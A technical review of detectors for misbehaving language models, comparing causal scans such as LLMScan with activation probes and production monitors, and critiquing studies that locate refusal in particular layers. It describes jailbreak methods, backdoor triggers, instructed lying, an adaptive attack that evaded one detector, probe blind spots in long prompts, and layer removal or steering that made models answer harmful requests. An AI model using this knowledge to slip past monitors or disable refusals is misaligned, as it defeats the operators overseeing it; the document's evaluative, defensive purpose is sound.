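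To elicit lies, the team put one of 16 instructions, chosen at random, before the question. The template for truthful answers starts with the word "Question". A program that read only the first word of each prompt, with no language model, would therefore separate the two classes perfectly (an AUC of 1.00) and beat the scan on MathQA.

The backdoor test has the same problem, because the trigger alone is enough to identify the class. Although a defender in practice would not know the trigger in advance, the detector in this test learns from labelled examples of triggered prompts. A simple word-counting classifier could learn the trigger from the same examples.

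Rules based only on the prompt would be less exact for jailbreaks, but the attack methods leave obvious signs in the text. GCG adds a strange string, the AutoDAN examples are full of stilted synonyms, and PAP typically adds a respectable reason for asking. The normal requests are short and blunt, and in the appendix's examples they are about different subjects from the jailbreaks. The appendix labels these examples as adversarial or non-adversarial prompts. Jailbreaks often fail, so the labels don't record what the model did.

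The toxicity test comes closest to measuring behaviour, because its labels depend on the model's responses, which counted as toxic if Perspective API scored them above 0.5. A refusal to insult anyone would normally be labelled non-toxic, whatever the prompt had asked for. The layer detector scored 0.94 to 0.98 on this test, which is the best evidence in the paper that layer effects are related to the coming response. However, the word "toxic" in a prompt could affect the layers by itself, and it also makes a toxic answer more likely.

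LLMScan may detect more than the wording of prompts, but a detector of wording alone would get almost the same score as a detector of misbehaviour. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, half include an instruction to lie. The model lies in response to 450 of the 500 instructed prompts and never otherwise. A detector that detects only the instruction gives the same high score to all 500 instructed prompts and the same low score to the rest. Its accuracy is 95% and its AUC is 0.95. Among the instructed prompts alone, its AUC is 0.5, because it gives the 450 lies and the 50 truthful answers the same score.

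The scan's interventions do not remove this confound, because the prompts differ between the two classes. A layer that processes instructions will have a different effect when the prompt contains an extra instruction, even if the model ignores it.

### Later reruns

Two other teams have since run the scan. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, compared it with a new detector on four models: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Sun is also a co-author of LLMScan. The scan's AUC was between 0.99 and 1.00 for three kinds of jailbreak. Two of the jailbreak types had only 50 prompts each, so a 70/30 split left about 15 for testing.

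As a control, Min and colleagues also trained the scan to flag 100 plain harmful requests, without any jailbreak, among ordinary instructions. It separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC between 0.98 and 1.00 on all four models. Safety-trained models commonly refuse plain harmful requests, and the original LLMScan experiments treated such requests as the *normal* class. The scan can therefore get a very high score from the subject of a request, even when the model is likely to behave well.

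Melo, Abreu and Pasareanu (2025), in *Microsaccade-Inspired Probing*, got much lower scores. They ran only the layer half of the scan, so their rerun is best compared with the layer-only results of Zhang and colleagues. Both teams tested Llama-3.1-8B, and on the nine prompt sources they shared, accuracy averaged 0.79 in the rerun and 0.93 in the original. Both scored 0.98 on GCG, but on SciQ, a set of science questions, the rerun scored 0.60 and the original 0.91.

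This rerun has its own weaknesses. Melo and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they may have set up the prompts or the classifier differently. Their baseline accuracies are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests about 50 test cases each. With so few cases, an accuracy of 0.80 has a standard error of nearly 0.06. Chance could explain some individual gaps but is unlikely to explain an average gap of 0.14 across nine tests. On toxicity, the layer scan had AUCs of only 0.38 to 0.69, but those tests used online text that already had toxicity labels or scores, so they may have measured something different from the original.

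The rival method, from Melo and colleagues, disturbs the model's information about word order once, then records how much every attention head changes. A small classifier trained on these changes had an AUC of 1.00 in all nine jailbreak tests. The method still worked overall when the team replaced its carefully designed disturbance with random noise, although the results varied more. If almost any disturbance can separate two sets of prompts, the sets probably differ in some obvious way.

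### The case for the scan

Zhang and colleagues can fairly reply that real jailbreaks and backdoor triggers do appear in the prompt. A detector that flags jailbreaks is useful to an operator who wants to block them, whether it predicts the answer or detects the attack. The method also uses the same procedure for four quite different problems, and the 16 versions of the instruction to lie prevent a detector from succeeding by memorising one sentence. It is also hard to collect examples of misbehaviour without provoking them, and provoking them usually means changing the prompt.

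These points support using the scan to detect suspicious prompts, but the natural alternatives for that task are programs that analyze the prompt text directly, which need much less computation. The paper's larger claim is that a model's "brain" works differently when it misbehaves. Testing this claim requires prompts whose wording is the same in both classes, or at least does not predict the label.

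The team did not test the scan against an attacker who knows about it. They argue that such an attacker would struggle because the scan combines many separate interventions, and because its measurements do not vary smoothly enough for the usual optimisation methods. Controlling dozens of effects at once would indeed be harder than controlling one. The smoothness argument is less convincing for layers, because each layer effect is the difference between two logits, and both logits vary smoothly with the model's internal values.

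### A fairer test

A test of behaviour should compare prompts of the same form and label each by what the model did. For lies, every prompt would include an instruction to answer falsely, and researchers would compare the questions the model answered falsely with those it answered truthfully. For jailbreaks, they would take many prompts from a single attack method and compare those that succeeded with those the model refused. Toxicity would need little new work, because Perspective API can classify the responses to requests for toxic remarks as toxic or non-toxic.

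Backdoors are harder, since a well-planted one works nearly every time. One option is to run the same prompts, with and without the trigger, through both the backdoored model and the original, where the trigger is just an odd word. The scan is detecting what the attacker planted if the trigger changes the causal map much more in the backdoored model, and detecting the word itself if the map changes just as much in the original.

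For the truthful prompts, useful controls would again include a harmless instruction of equal length, and also an instruction that mentions lying but asks for the truth. A detector that flags these controls is responding to the wording of the prompt rather than to lying.

Min and colleagues tested their own detector on prompt injections, which are commands hidden in material that a model has to process, such as an email. In each of two settings, they took 100 documents and prepared a clean version of each, along with versions containing an injected command. The correlation between injection length and detector score was negative in all eight combinations of model and setting, from −0.17 to −0.67, so the added length alone does not explain the detector's success. But they labelled each document by whether it contained an injection, not by whether the model obeyed it.

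Even with prompts of the same form, some wording will predict the outcome. For example, a model may comply with jailbreaks about minor offences more often than with those about weapons. Researchers should train an ordinary text classifier on the same prompts and labels, without access to the model, and report its score next to the scan's. If the text classifier reaches an AUC of 0.90 and the scan 0.92, most of what the scan detects could be predicted from the prompt alone.

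## Is intervening worth the cost when activations can simply be read?

A detector that reads activations adds almost no computation, because the model computes those activations anyway. In the LLMScan tests, two such detectors, TTPD and RepE, roughly matched the scan on three of the four models. Zhao and colleagues compared reading with intervening more directly in *SoK*, using the same prompts, models and type of classifier for both. The best reading methods performed clearly better and ran many times faster. Sun co-authored both papers, so this result does not come from a rival group.

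### Five kinds of features

The comparison covers Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Every detector is a small network with two hidden layers, and only its inputs differ.

The program computes two kinds of features from interventions. For the token features, it replaces each token with padding, measures the changes in logits, and summarises them with LLMScan's five statistics. It adds the original logit as another token feature. For the layer features, it removes each layer in turn and then each group of three consecutive layers, which gives 32 + 30 = 62 effects in a 32-layer model.

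The other features come from one normal run:

- **Neuron features** are the outputs of probes. For each layer, a logistic regression reads the activations and estimates the probability that the prompt is harmful. The detector gets one probability per layer.
- **Representation features** are distances. The team compresses each layer's activations to a few dimensions and finds the average position of benign prompts and of harmful ones. If a new prompt is 6 units from the benign average and 2 from the harmful one, the detector gets 6, 2 and their ratio, 3.
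- **Layer-consistency features** measure how much the activations change direction from one layer to the next, after averaging over all tokens.

The paper describes the neuron and representation features as causal too. In separate experiments, the team did intervene by switching off neurons or shifting representations. But the detectors use only probabilities and distances computed from an unmodified run, which are correlational.

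### Scores and running times

The table gives the range of F1 scores across the three models, and the average time per prompt. The backdoor column covers four ways of planting a backdoor, and the toxicity column covers three sets of prompts.

| Features | GCG | AutoDAN | Backdoors | Toxicity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token (intervention) | 0.43–0.60 | 0.80–0.87 | 0.56–0.91 | 0.60–0.71 | 2.9–4.4 |
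| Layer (intervention) | 0.84–0.92 | 0.71–0.86 | 0.65–0.98 | 0.80–0.90 | 1.9–2.9 |
| Neuron (reading) | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Representation (reading) | 0.98–0.99 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.92–0.99 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.07–0.10 |
| Layer consistency (reading) | 0.78–0.97 | 0.75–0.98 | 0.62–0.87 | 0.80–0.93 | 0.05–0.09 |

Computing the token and layer effects needed for a full causal map took 5.0 to 7.2 seconds, about 40 to 75 times as long as computing the neuron or representation features. About half of the layer runs were three-layer removals, which LLMScan does not use, so its layer scan would be faster. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the neuron and representation detectors are the most practical for real-world use.

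Reading activations does not guarantee a high score. Layer consistency averaged 0.88 on GCG, the same as the layer interventions, though it took about 0.05 seconds on two of the models. The neuron detector had an advantage because its logistic regressions had learned from labelled prompts which of a layer's thousands of values separate harmful prompts from benign ones. A layer effect reduces all those values to one number without using labels.

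The scan also adds no information beyond what the activations contain, because the effect of skipping a layer depends only on the activations entering that layer and the model's fixed parameters. Intervening can make this information easier for a small classifier to use, but in these tests the scan still performed worse than the probes.

The size of the gap is less certain because the benign prompts are ordinary instructions from a different dataset, Alpaca, while the jailbreaks are built on harmful requests from AdvBench. The logistic regressions were trained on these same two sources, so they could score well just by recognising a harmful subject. They may also have been trained on the plain versions of requests that later appeared in the test as jailbreaks. The toxicity prompts are beginnings of sentences from the web, which look nothing like instructions. These differences could raise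 every detector's score, but they probably help probes most, since activations represent a prompt's subject and format directly.

The comparison also leaves out LLMScan's attention measurements. For jailbreaks, backdoors and toxicity, it leaves out the combined detector as well. The poor token scores on GCG therefore don't show that LLMScan would fail there.

Some of the reported detection rates cannot be right. On GCG with Llama-2-7B, the token detector has an F1 of 0.43 and a stated detection rate of 59.6%. The paper describes using equal numbers of jailbreaks and benign prompts, so both figures could hold only if there were 118 false alarms per 100 benign prompts. The 59.6% would make sense as accuracy, so the F1 scores are the safer basis for comparison.

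### A detection rate of 100%

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, the token detector caught 100% of the target prompts for both Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1, but its F1 was only 0.698. With a detection rate of 1, F1 is 2P/(P + 1), so the precision P must have been 0.698/(2 − 0.698), or about 0.54. The detector therefore raised about 87 false alarms for every 100 target prompts it caught. If the two classes were equally large, it flagged 87% of the benign prompts. If 54% of the test prompts came from TruthfulQA, it flagged every prompt in the test.

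On a balanced test, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.667. None of the five kinds of features did much better than that on TruthfulQA, and the neuron and representation detectors scored lower, between 0.48 and 0.60.

The team then combined features and got very different results:

| Features | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 0.526 | 0.524 | 0.523 |
| Representation | 0.476 | 0.591 | 0.598 |
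| Neuron and representation | 0.995 | 0.981 | 0.753 |
| Token and layer | 0.672 | 0.564 | 0.663 |
| Neuron, representation, token and layer | 0.987 | 0.956 | 0.971 |

Two features that are useless separately can be decisive when combined, for example if a prompt is suspicious only when exactly one of them is high. But a jump from about 0.5 to 0.995 is extraordinary, and Zhao and colleagues say only that the signals complement each other. Overlap between the training and test data, or another difference in how the team trained the combined detectors, could also produce the jump.

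The paper's only direct evidence on whether interventions add anything to reading activations comes from combining the two. Adding token and layer features slightly lowered the score on Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 but raised it from 0.753 to 0.971 on Llama-3.1. If the combined scores are sound, the interventions helped on one of the three models.

### Tracing in advance, reading at run time

Researchers can also intervene once, while designing a detector, and then only read activations when the detector is in use. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used activation patching in this way to find where a model prepares to refuse.

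One experiment used pairs of prompts that differed in one key word, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake. Activations from the harmful run were copied into the harmless run, three consecutive layers at a time, to see whether the model would refuse the harmless request. Copying from positions before the key word had no effect, because the prompts are identical up to that point.

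Patching the key word itself could cause a refusal even in early layers. Patching the next token had little effect in the early layers but a very strong one in the middle layers. The effect weakened at later positions and partly recovered at the last token. The same pattern appeared on average across 40 pairs. In a further test with 160 pairs on two small models, patching just after the key word in Llama-3.2-3B caused refusals in over 60% of cases at best, compared with about 30% at the last token. Patching six tokens at once removed this difference. The prompts were so short that a six-token window at the end often included the position after the key word.

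These results show that the copied activations are sufficient to cause a refusal, but not that they are necessary. They also suggest a weakness in detectors that read only the last token. GCG adds its strange string after the harmful request. Because information flows only forward, the string can change activations at the end of the prompt but not those at the request.

The team's detector, SALO, therefore reads the residual stream at every token in 11 middle layers. A small network scans this grid in patches three layers deep and two, three or five tokens wide, and keeps the strongest response of each kind. SALO needs no interventions at run time. The team trained it on about 5,500 prompts without known jailbreaks and set its threshold to flag 10% of the safe prompts in XSTest, many of which are written to resemble harmful ones. In the table below, prefilling is an attack that supplies the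 beginning of a compliant answer.

| Model | Detector | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | SALO | 99.4% | 88.3% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Linear probe | 96.5% | 82.9% | 99.2% |
| Mistral-7B | SALO | 99.4% | 96.5% | 98.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Linear probe | 68.1% | 71.0% | 32.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SALO | 98.8% | 85.4% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Linear probe | 87.3% | 64.2% | 98.8% |

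SALO's detection rates on GCG were 5 to 26 percentage points higher than the linear probe's. A simpler detector that compared only the last token with a fixed "refusal direction" caught less than 1% of GCG prompts on Llama-3.1 and none on Qwen2.5, as expected from the patching results. A version of GCG designed to lower SALO's score reduced detection from 98.6% to 84.3% on 70 prompts, but most of the prompts that escaped detection no longer produced a harmful answer. That attack ran for only 50 optimisation steps, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

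It is less clear how much SALO's success depends on the exact places that patching identified. Shifting the window of layers up or down by two on Qwen2.5 changed detection rates by at most three points, and Hu and colleagues say that roughly the middle third of the layers is enough. Looking at single positions instead of patches lowered detection of GCG on Llama-3.1 from 85% to 80% but made little difference elsewhere. However, replacing the strongest response with an average reduced detection of AutoDAN from 100% to zero. The most valuable lesson from the tracing was apparently that the signal is concentrated in a few tokens, so averaging over the prompt dilutes it.

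The method in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) reverses this order. It reads activations to find layers where jailbreaks stand out, then intervenes by skipping those layers when a suspicious prompt arrives. On a Llama-3.1-8B model without its safety training, this blocked 78% of jailbreaks and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of benign prompts. The intervention is a defence rather than a measurement. Kadali and Papalexakis also caution that a layer where jailbreaks are easy to recognise does not necessarily cause them.

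### A prompt of 4,000 tokens

The timings in *SoK* are averages over its test prompts, and longer prompts take far longer to scan. A full scan of a 32-layer model takes 4,033 runs for a prompt of 4,000 tokens, about the length of a long article.

If the model answers the prompt in 500 tokens, it processes 4,500 tokens, including the prompt. The scan's 4,032 extra runs process 4,000 tokens each, or 16.1 million in total, which is about 3,600 times as many. Reusing stored results, as described earlier, roughly halves this to 1,800 times. With the same reuse, a scan of the layers alone requires about 14 times as much computation as the answer. It would take less than 14 times as long, because a model can process the tokens of a prompt in parallel but has to generate an answer one token at a time.

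Many current uses involve much longer texts. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, studied sessions in which a model works as an agent, using software tools over many steps. The median test session was about 19,000 tokens long, and the longest was about 221,000. A single token scan of the median session would take over 19,000 runs, and the operator would have to repeat the scan as the session continued.

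A probe needs only a small, fixed amount of computation per token. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a linear probe reading every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model as a monitor would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. Reading only a few layers would therefore save little computation, and when the team tried fewer layers on Claude Sonnet 4, the probe missed more attacks.

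### One harmful request in 10,000

Speed alone does not make a detector usable. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, and that a detector catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of a million requests:

| | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

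There are about 101 false alarms for each harmful request caught, so fewer than 1% of the warnings are correct. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the warnings to be correct.

Tests of causal scans have used far too few benign prompts to show a false-positive rate below 0.01%. *SoK* used about 250 for each jailbreak method. Even if a detector flagged none of them, its actual false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. Showing a rate below 0.01% would take about 30,000 benign prompts with no false alarms.

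Ordinary text can cause false alarms. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to recognise situations with serious consequences. It flagged the sentence "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit", presumably because of the word "emergency".

The usual remedy is a cascade, in which one detector checks every request and a second, which needs more compute, checks only the requests the first one flags. Suppose the second detector has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently. Of the 10,098 flagged requests in the table, it would also flag 98 harmful ones and 100 benign ones. About half of the final warnings would then be correct, and the second detector would have run on only 1% of requests. In practice, the improvement is usually smaller because both detectors may fail on the same prompts.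 McKenzie and colleagues found that a probe combined with a language-model classifier did better than either alone, even when the classifier was the weaker of the two.

### What companies run

Anthropic's early safeguards used separate language models to check prompts and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that these models added 23.7% to the cost of running the protected model and raised the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic then looked for a cheaper method and found in a 2025 study that a linear probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model.

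Cunningham and colleagues describe the newer system, a cascade aimed mainly at requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout each exchange. If the probe's score is high, a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the text, and the system combines the two scores. The probe suits this design because its mistakes overlapped less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' mistakes overlapped with each other.

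From December 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic tested the system on real traffic. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of requests, or 500 per million, for refusal. If 100 per million were harmful, as in the example above, at least 400 of the 500 would be false alarms, which is a far better ratio than in that example. The system used 3.5% as much computation as the team's version of the earlier safeguards. Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to break it and found one serious vulnerability, but no single jailbreak worked on all eight target questions.

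Google uses probes in public versions of Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) designed these probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They set thresholds by weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Their selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as using Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier, and both missed 8.6% of short attack prompts. The probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, while Flash missed 21%. The probe also flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts. Using Flash for the 8% of cases in which the probe was least certain gave a lower overall error than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

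The Google team also encountered dilution. When a harmful request was hidden in a very long prompt, a linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of attacks. Probes that took the highest score over short stretches of text missed about 3%. Kramár and colleagues found this solution by comparing designs, without causal tracing, and an automated search for better designs found a similar one. Hu and colleagues reached much the same solution from their patching results.

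Reflection AI trained the newest of these probes on its own model, Beam. Alfano and colleagues divided long sessions into short passages and labelled each by whether it contained a harmful request or harmful help. They labelled a refusal after a harmful request as benign. With a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of benign sessions, the probe caught 94.7% of harmful requests and 92.4% of harmful help.

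It may still respond partly to context. At that threshold, it flagged 21% of the passages labelled benign in harmful sessions, but only 0.8% of passages in entirely benign sessions. However, when the team checked those flagged passages in harmful sessions, many seemed to contain something harmful that the labels had missed. It also raised false alarms in 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. A stricter threshold reduced this to 0.09%, or three sessions, but the share of harmful passages caught fell from 93% to 65%.

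Running even a small probe slows output somewhat. When the probe shared hardware with Beam and 64 people used the model at once, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. With an extra processor for the probe, output fell by only 0.6%. Operators who cannot accept any delay can run the probe in parallel and act on its warnings afterwards. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a free software library that supports both arrangements.

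None of these systems intervenes on the model to detect misuse. A causal scan could in principle replace the text classifier in a cascade, so that it ran only on suspicious requests. If a probe flagged 5.5% of requests for scanning, the rate at which Anthropic's probe flagged them, and each request had 4,000 tokens and a 500-token answer, scanning only the layers would add about 76% to the total computation. Anthropic's earlier safeguards, which the company considered too expensive, added about 24%. To justify the extra computation, the scan would have to catch misbehaviour that both the probe and a text classifier miss, and no published comparison has tested whether it does.

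## Which layers and neurons do causal studies hold responsible?

Researchers also use interventions to find which parts of a model produce unsafe behaviour. If a few layers accounted for most refusals, a scan could skip only those layers and need much less computation, and developers would know which parts of a model to protect. But the published findings conflict. Two papers from the Singapore group place the responsible layers at the beginning of the network, a 2026 paper from Worcester Polytechnic Institute places them at the end, and several others place them in the middle.

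### Early layers in Llama-2

The case for early layers began with Casper. Zhao and colleagues gave Llama-2-13B 25 benign questions, 25 harmful requests and 25 jailbreaks. They skipped one layer at a time and calculated the kurtosis of the layers' effects, which is high when a few layers dominate. It averaged 6.6 for benign questions, 35.6 for harmful requests and 3.2 for jailbreaks. The highest possible kurtosis for the 39 layers they measured is about 37, so on harmful requests a single layer stood out almost as much as it could have. That was the model's fourth layer, labelled layer 3 in Casper because its numbering leaves out the first.

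Zhao and colleagues concluded that safety training had overfitted this layer to familiar harmful prompts. But in their example, the model still refused a harmful request when they skipped the layer, although the reported score for the first word of the refusal fell from 0.998 to 0.374. When they asked for the largest planet in the solar system, the model without this layer greeted the user and said it could not give harmful, unethical or illegal answers. They took this as a sign that the layer distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. The model may instead have failed to process the question and based its answer on its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. Llama-2's system prompt contains a very similar list of forbidden content.

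In Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-13B (a chat model built on Llama-2-13B), the second layer had the largest effect. Skipping it made both models print strings of zeros or ones, whether the prompt was harmful or benign. A layer that is necessary for any coherent output will also appear necessary for refusals.

The high kurtosis on harmful requests may also have a simpler cause. The paper calls its measurements logits, but the reported values lie between 0 and 1, so they are probably probabilities. Suppose the first word of an answer leads its only rival by 7 logits, which gives it a probability of 0.999. If skipping a layer reduces the lead by 2, the probability falls by only 0.006. If the lead had been 1, the same reduction would have lowered the probability by 0.46, or 80 times as much. Llama-2 gives its refusals very high probabilities. In the paper's examples, skipping layer 1, 20 or 39 left the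 first word of a refusal with a value of at least 0.99, while the values for benign questions and jailbreaks were between 0.30 and 0.89. Most layers could therefore seem unimportant for refusals just because the probability started so close to 1 that only a very disruptive intervention would lower it noticeably.

In a later paper, *SoK*, Zhao and colleagues instead removed runs of consecutive layers. They defined a layer's effect as the share of harmful requests for which removing at least one run containing that layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer. In Llama-2-7B, this share peaked at about 0.76 for layer 2, fell sharply from layer 3 to layer 5 and was close to zero beyond layer 13. They describe layers 2 to 12 as the ones critical to safety.

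This definition attributes some of a layer's effect to its neighbours. If only layer 3 mattered and the team removed runs of up to three layers, the runs containing layer 3 would span layers 1 to 5, so all five layers would get the maximum effect of 1. The near-zero values for layers 19 to 32 are more informative, because they mean that removing late layers almost never produced a harmful answer.

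The same paper reports that removing layers raised the share of harmful answers from 0% to between 91% and 93% on three models. It counted a request as a success if *any* removal produced an answer that the automated judge, GPT-4o, considered harmful. A 32-layer model has 93 runs of one to three consecutive layers. If removing each run had an independent 1% chance of success, 61% of requests would count as successes. Real removals overlap and are not independent, but the example shows how a small chance per attempt can produce a high success rate over many attempts.

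The two papers' results are also hard to reconcile. In the 2023 paper, skipping the second layer of Llama-2-7B produced strings of zeros, which no judge should consider harmful. In *SoK*, layer 2 has the highest score for producing harmful answers. These are the same layer if *SoK* numbers its layers from one, but it may number them from zero, in which case its layer 2 is the model's third.

### A rival explanation

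Casper also found that setting a single value in the residual stream to zero turned the output into gibberish. This was value number 2,100 of the 5,120 at each position in Llama-2-13B and Vicuna-13B, and number 2,533 of 4,096 in Llama-2-7B. The team could not explain why this happened.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for Casper's two mysterious neurons. A handful of values in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than typical ones. In Llama-2-7B, the largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. These massive activations always occur in the same few places, mainly at the first token, and hardly change from one text to another. They are in dimensions 1415 and 2533 in Llama-2-7B and dimensions 2100 and 4743 in Llama-2-13B, and Casper's two neurons are among these four.

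Massive activations appear abruptly after layer 2 of Llama-2-7B and layer 4 of Llama-2-13B, which are also the layers that Casper identified as dominant once we correct for its numbering. When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations of Llama-2-7B to zero, its average accuracy on five ordinary tests fell from 69% to 37%. Setting the same number of typical values to zero did not lower accuracy. Replacing the massive activations with their averages over many texts also left accuracy unchanged, so the model's accuracy depends on their presence, but the model does not use them to carry information about the prompt. Later layers direct much of their attention to the tokens that hold these activations.

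The early "safety layer" of Llama-2-7B may therefore just be the layer that produces these constants, which would explain why skipping it ruins answers to both benign and harmful prompts. The explanation fits Llama-2-13B less well. Without its fourth layer, that model still wrote fluent sentences about the planet question, which it probably could not have done without massive activations. Perhaps a later layer produced them instead. Value 2,100 also had its largest effect slightly before the layer where the massive activation appears. One could test this by skipping the layer and writing the average massive activations back into the stream. If refusals then returned to normal, the layer's apparent role in safety would have come from the constants.

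Other models have similar weak points. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set a few individual parameters to zero in OLMo-7B, an open model. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose about 4,400-fold. They saw a similar collapse in four other models, but not in five more where they chose parameters by size alone. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing early or late layers is especially likely to make a model repeat itself. A study of safety therefore has to measure how each removal affects ordinary answers. Casper did this in a few examples, but the layer scores in *SoK* cover only harmful requests.

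### Layer profiles without locations

LLMScan's layer effects show how evenly layers contribute, but not which layers matter. Zhang and colleagues pooled the effects of all layers and plotted their distribution for each kind of response, so a model in which only layer 2 mattered would produce the same plot as one in which only layer 30 did.

Lies had flatter profiles than truthful answers, except in Llama-3.1. In the jailbreak tests, effects varied more when the model complied than when it refused. Toxic answers also had a larger interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values) than non-toxic ones. The team suggests that harmful and toxic answers engage more layers because they are more complex to produce.

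In the jailbreak results of both LLMScan and Casper's study, refusals depended on a few layers and compliance on many. But LLMScan may share Casper's problem with very confident refusals. It reports logit differences generally below 0.2, which is small for logits but would be normal for probabilities.

For the backdoor CTBA, the team describes the effects as narrowly distributed but with a relatively large interquartile range, and concludes that the trigger significantly influences only a few layers. However, a large interquartile range with short tails suggests that many layers have moderate effects and none stands out.

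### The case for late layers

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, used activation patching instead of skipping. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones that differed in a few words, such as a request for a tutorial on making a bomb and one on making a book. They then ran the harmful request again with one component's activations copied from the harmless run. The indirect effect of component M is

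IE(M) = ‖P_hf − P_hl‖ − ‖P*_hf(M) − P_hl‖,

where P_hl and P_hf are the model's probabilities for the next token after the harmless and harmful prompts, and P*_hf(M) is the harmful prompt's probabilities after patching. The bars mean that we add up the absolute differences over all tokens.

Suppose there are only three tokens, with probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) after the harmless prompt and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) after the harmful one. The distance between them is 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.2. If patching changes the harmful prompt's probabilities to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the distance falls to 0.6, so the indirect effect is 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6. A negative effect means patching moved the prediction further from the harmless one.

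Ganguli and Moraffah studied six Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Middle layers had effects near zero, late layers had positive effects, and the last layer had a negative effect in every model. Within the late layers, most of the effect came from MLP blocks. It reached about 0.25 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.15 in Qwen2.5-7B, but only 0.05 in the chat version of Llama-3.2-3B. They conclude that late MLP blocks generate harmful content and signal its harmfulness to the last layer, which acts as a gate.

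The formula measures only whether the next token becomes more like the one that would follow the harmless prompt, not whether the output is harmful or the model refuses. In the paper's case study, on the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, the most probable next token after the request about a bomb was "calor". Patching layer 22 or layer 24 changed it to "shelter", and patching layer 27 changed it to "shell". The team interprets these changes as a bypass of the model's safety guardrails. But "calor" is probably the start of "calorimeter", since a bomb calorimeter is a laboratory instrument for measuring heat, and the other two tokens also form ordinary terms, "bomb shelter" and "bombshell". The model seems to have been completing the user's sentence, so there was no refusal for the patch to bypass.

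Chat models normally receive each request inside a chat template, which uses markers to show where the user's message ends and the answer should begin. The paper doesn't mention a template, and its sample outputs suggest that the team didn't use one. Before any steering, the model responded to a request for a violent video game by adding a phrase to the request. Without a template, even a model with safety training may treat the prompt as unfinished text.

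The late MLP effect was about as large in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B as in the chat version. Base models have not yet been trained as chat assistants, so they are much less likely to refuse. This is further evidence that the effect probably reflects how the model predicts the word after "bomb" or "book", rather than refusal.

It is also unclear what the team copied when they patched a whole layer. They describe replacing all the hidden states in the layer. If they had replaced the residual stream at every position, the rest of the computation would exactly match the harmless run, and every layer, including the last, would have the same maximum effect. The near-zero and negative values must therefore come from a different intervention, perhaps one that replaced only what each layer adds to the stream. That could explain the last layer's negative effect, because an adjustment computed for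 "book" may not suit a stream that still represents "bomb". The MLP results are easier to interpret because the team specify that they replaced each block's output before it was added to the stream.

The team also found that patching the last quarter of the prompt had the largest effect. They suggest that this part often contains context that makes a request seem harmless. But the model predicts the next token from the last position, so late-layer changes there would matter most whatever the prompt contained.

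In a safety test, a defence that steered three late layers towards harmless activations improved the model's handling of harmful prompts by about 4%. This is limited evidence that late layers can influence refusals.

### Why the answers differ

*SoK* contains a comparison that explains much of the disagreement. Besides removing layers, Zhao and colleagues restricted two other interventions to groups of seven layers in Llama-2-7B. One switched off the neurons they had classified as critical to safety. The other pushed the residual stream on harmful requests towards its average on benign prompts. The table gives the share of 500 harmful requests that the model then answered harmfully:

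| Layers changed | Neurons switched off | Residual stream pushed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46.8% | 92.8% |
| 2–8 | 10.8% | 66.8% |
| 12–18 | 8.0% | 58.4% |
| 22–28 | 0.4% | 54.8% |

Late layers seem irrelevant when the team removes them or switches off their neurons, but pushing the stream in those layers still works on more than half of the requests. These results can both hold because removing a layer tests whether the model needs what that layer adds, while pushing the stream tests whether the output can still change at that point. It usually can, because the stream carries everything that earlier layers have contributed. The advantage of early over middle layers is small. For neurons, it is 54 requests to 40, which could easily be due to chance.

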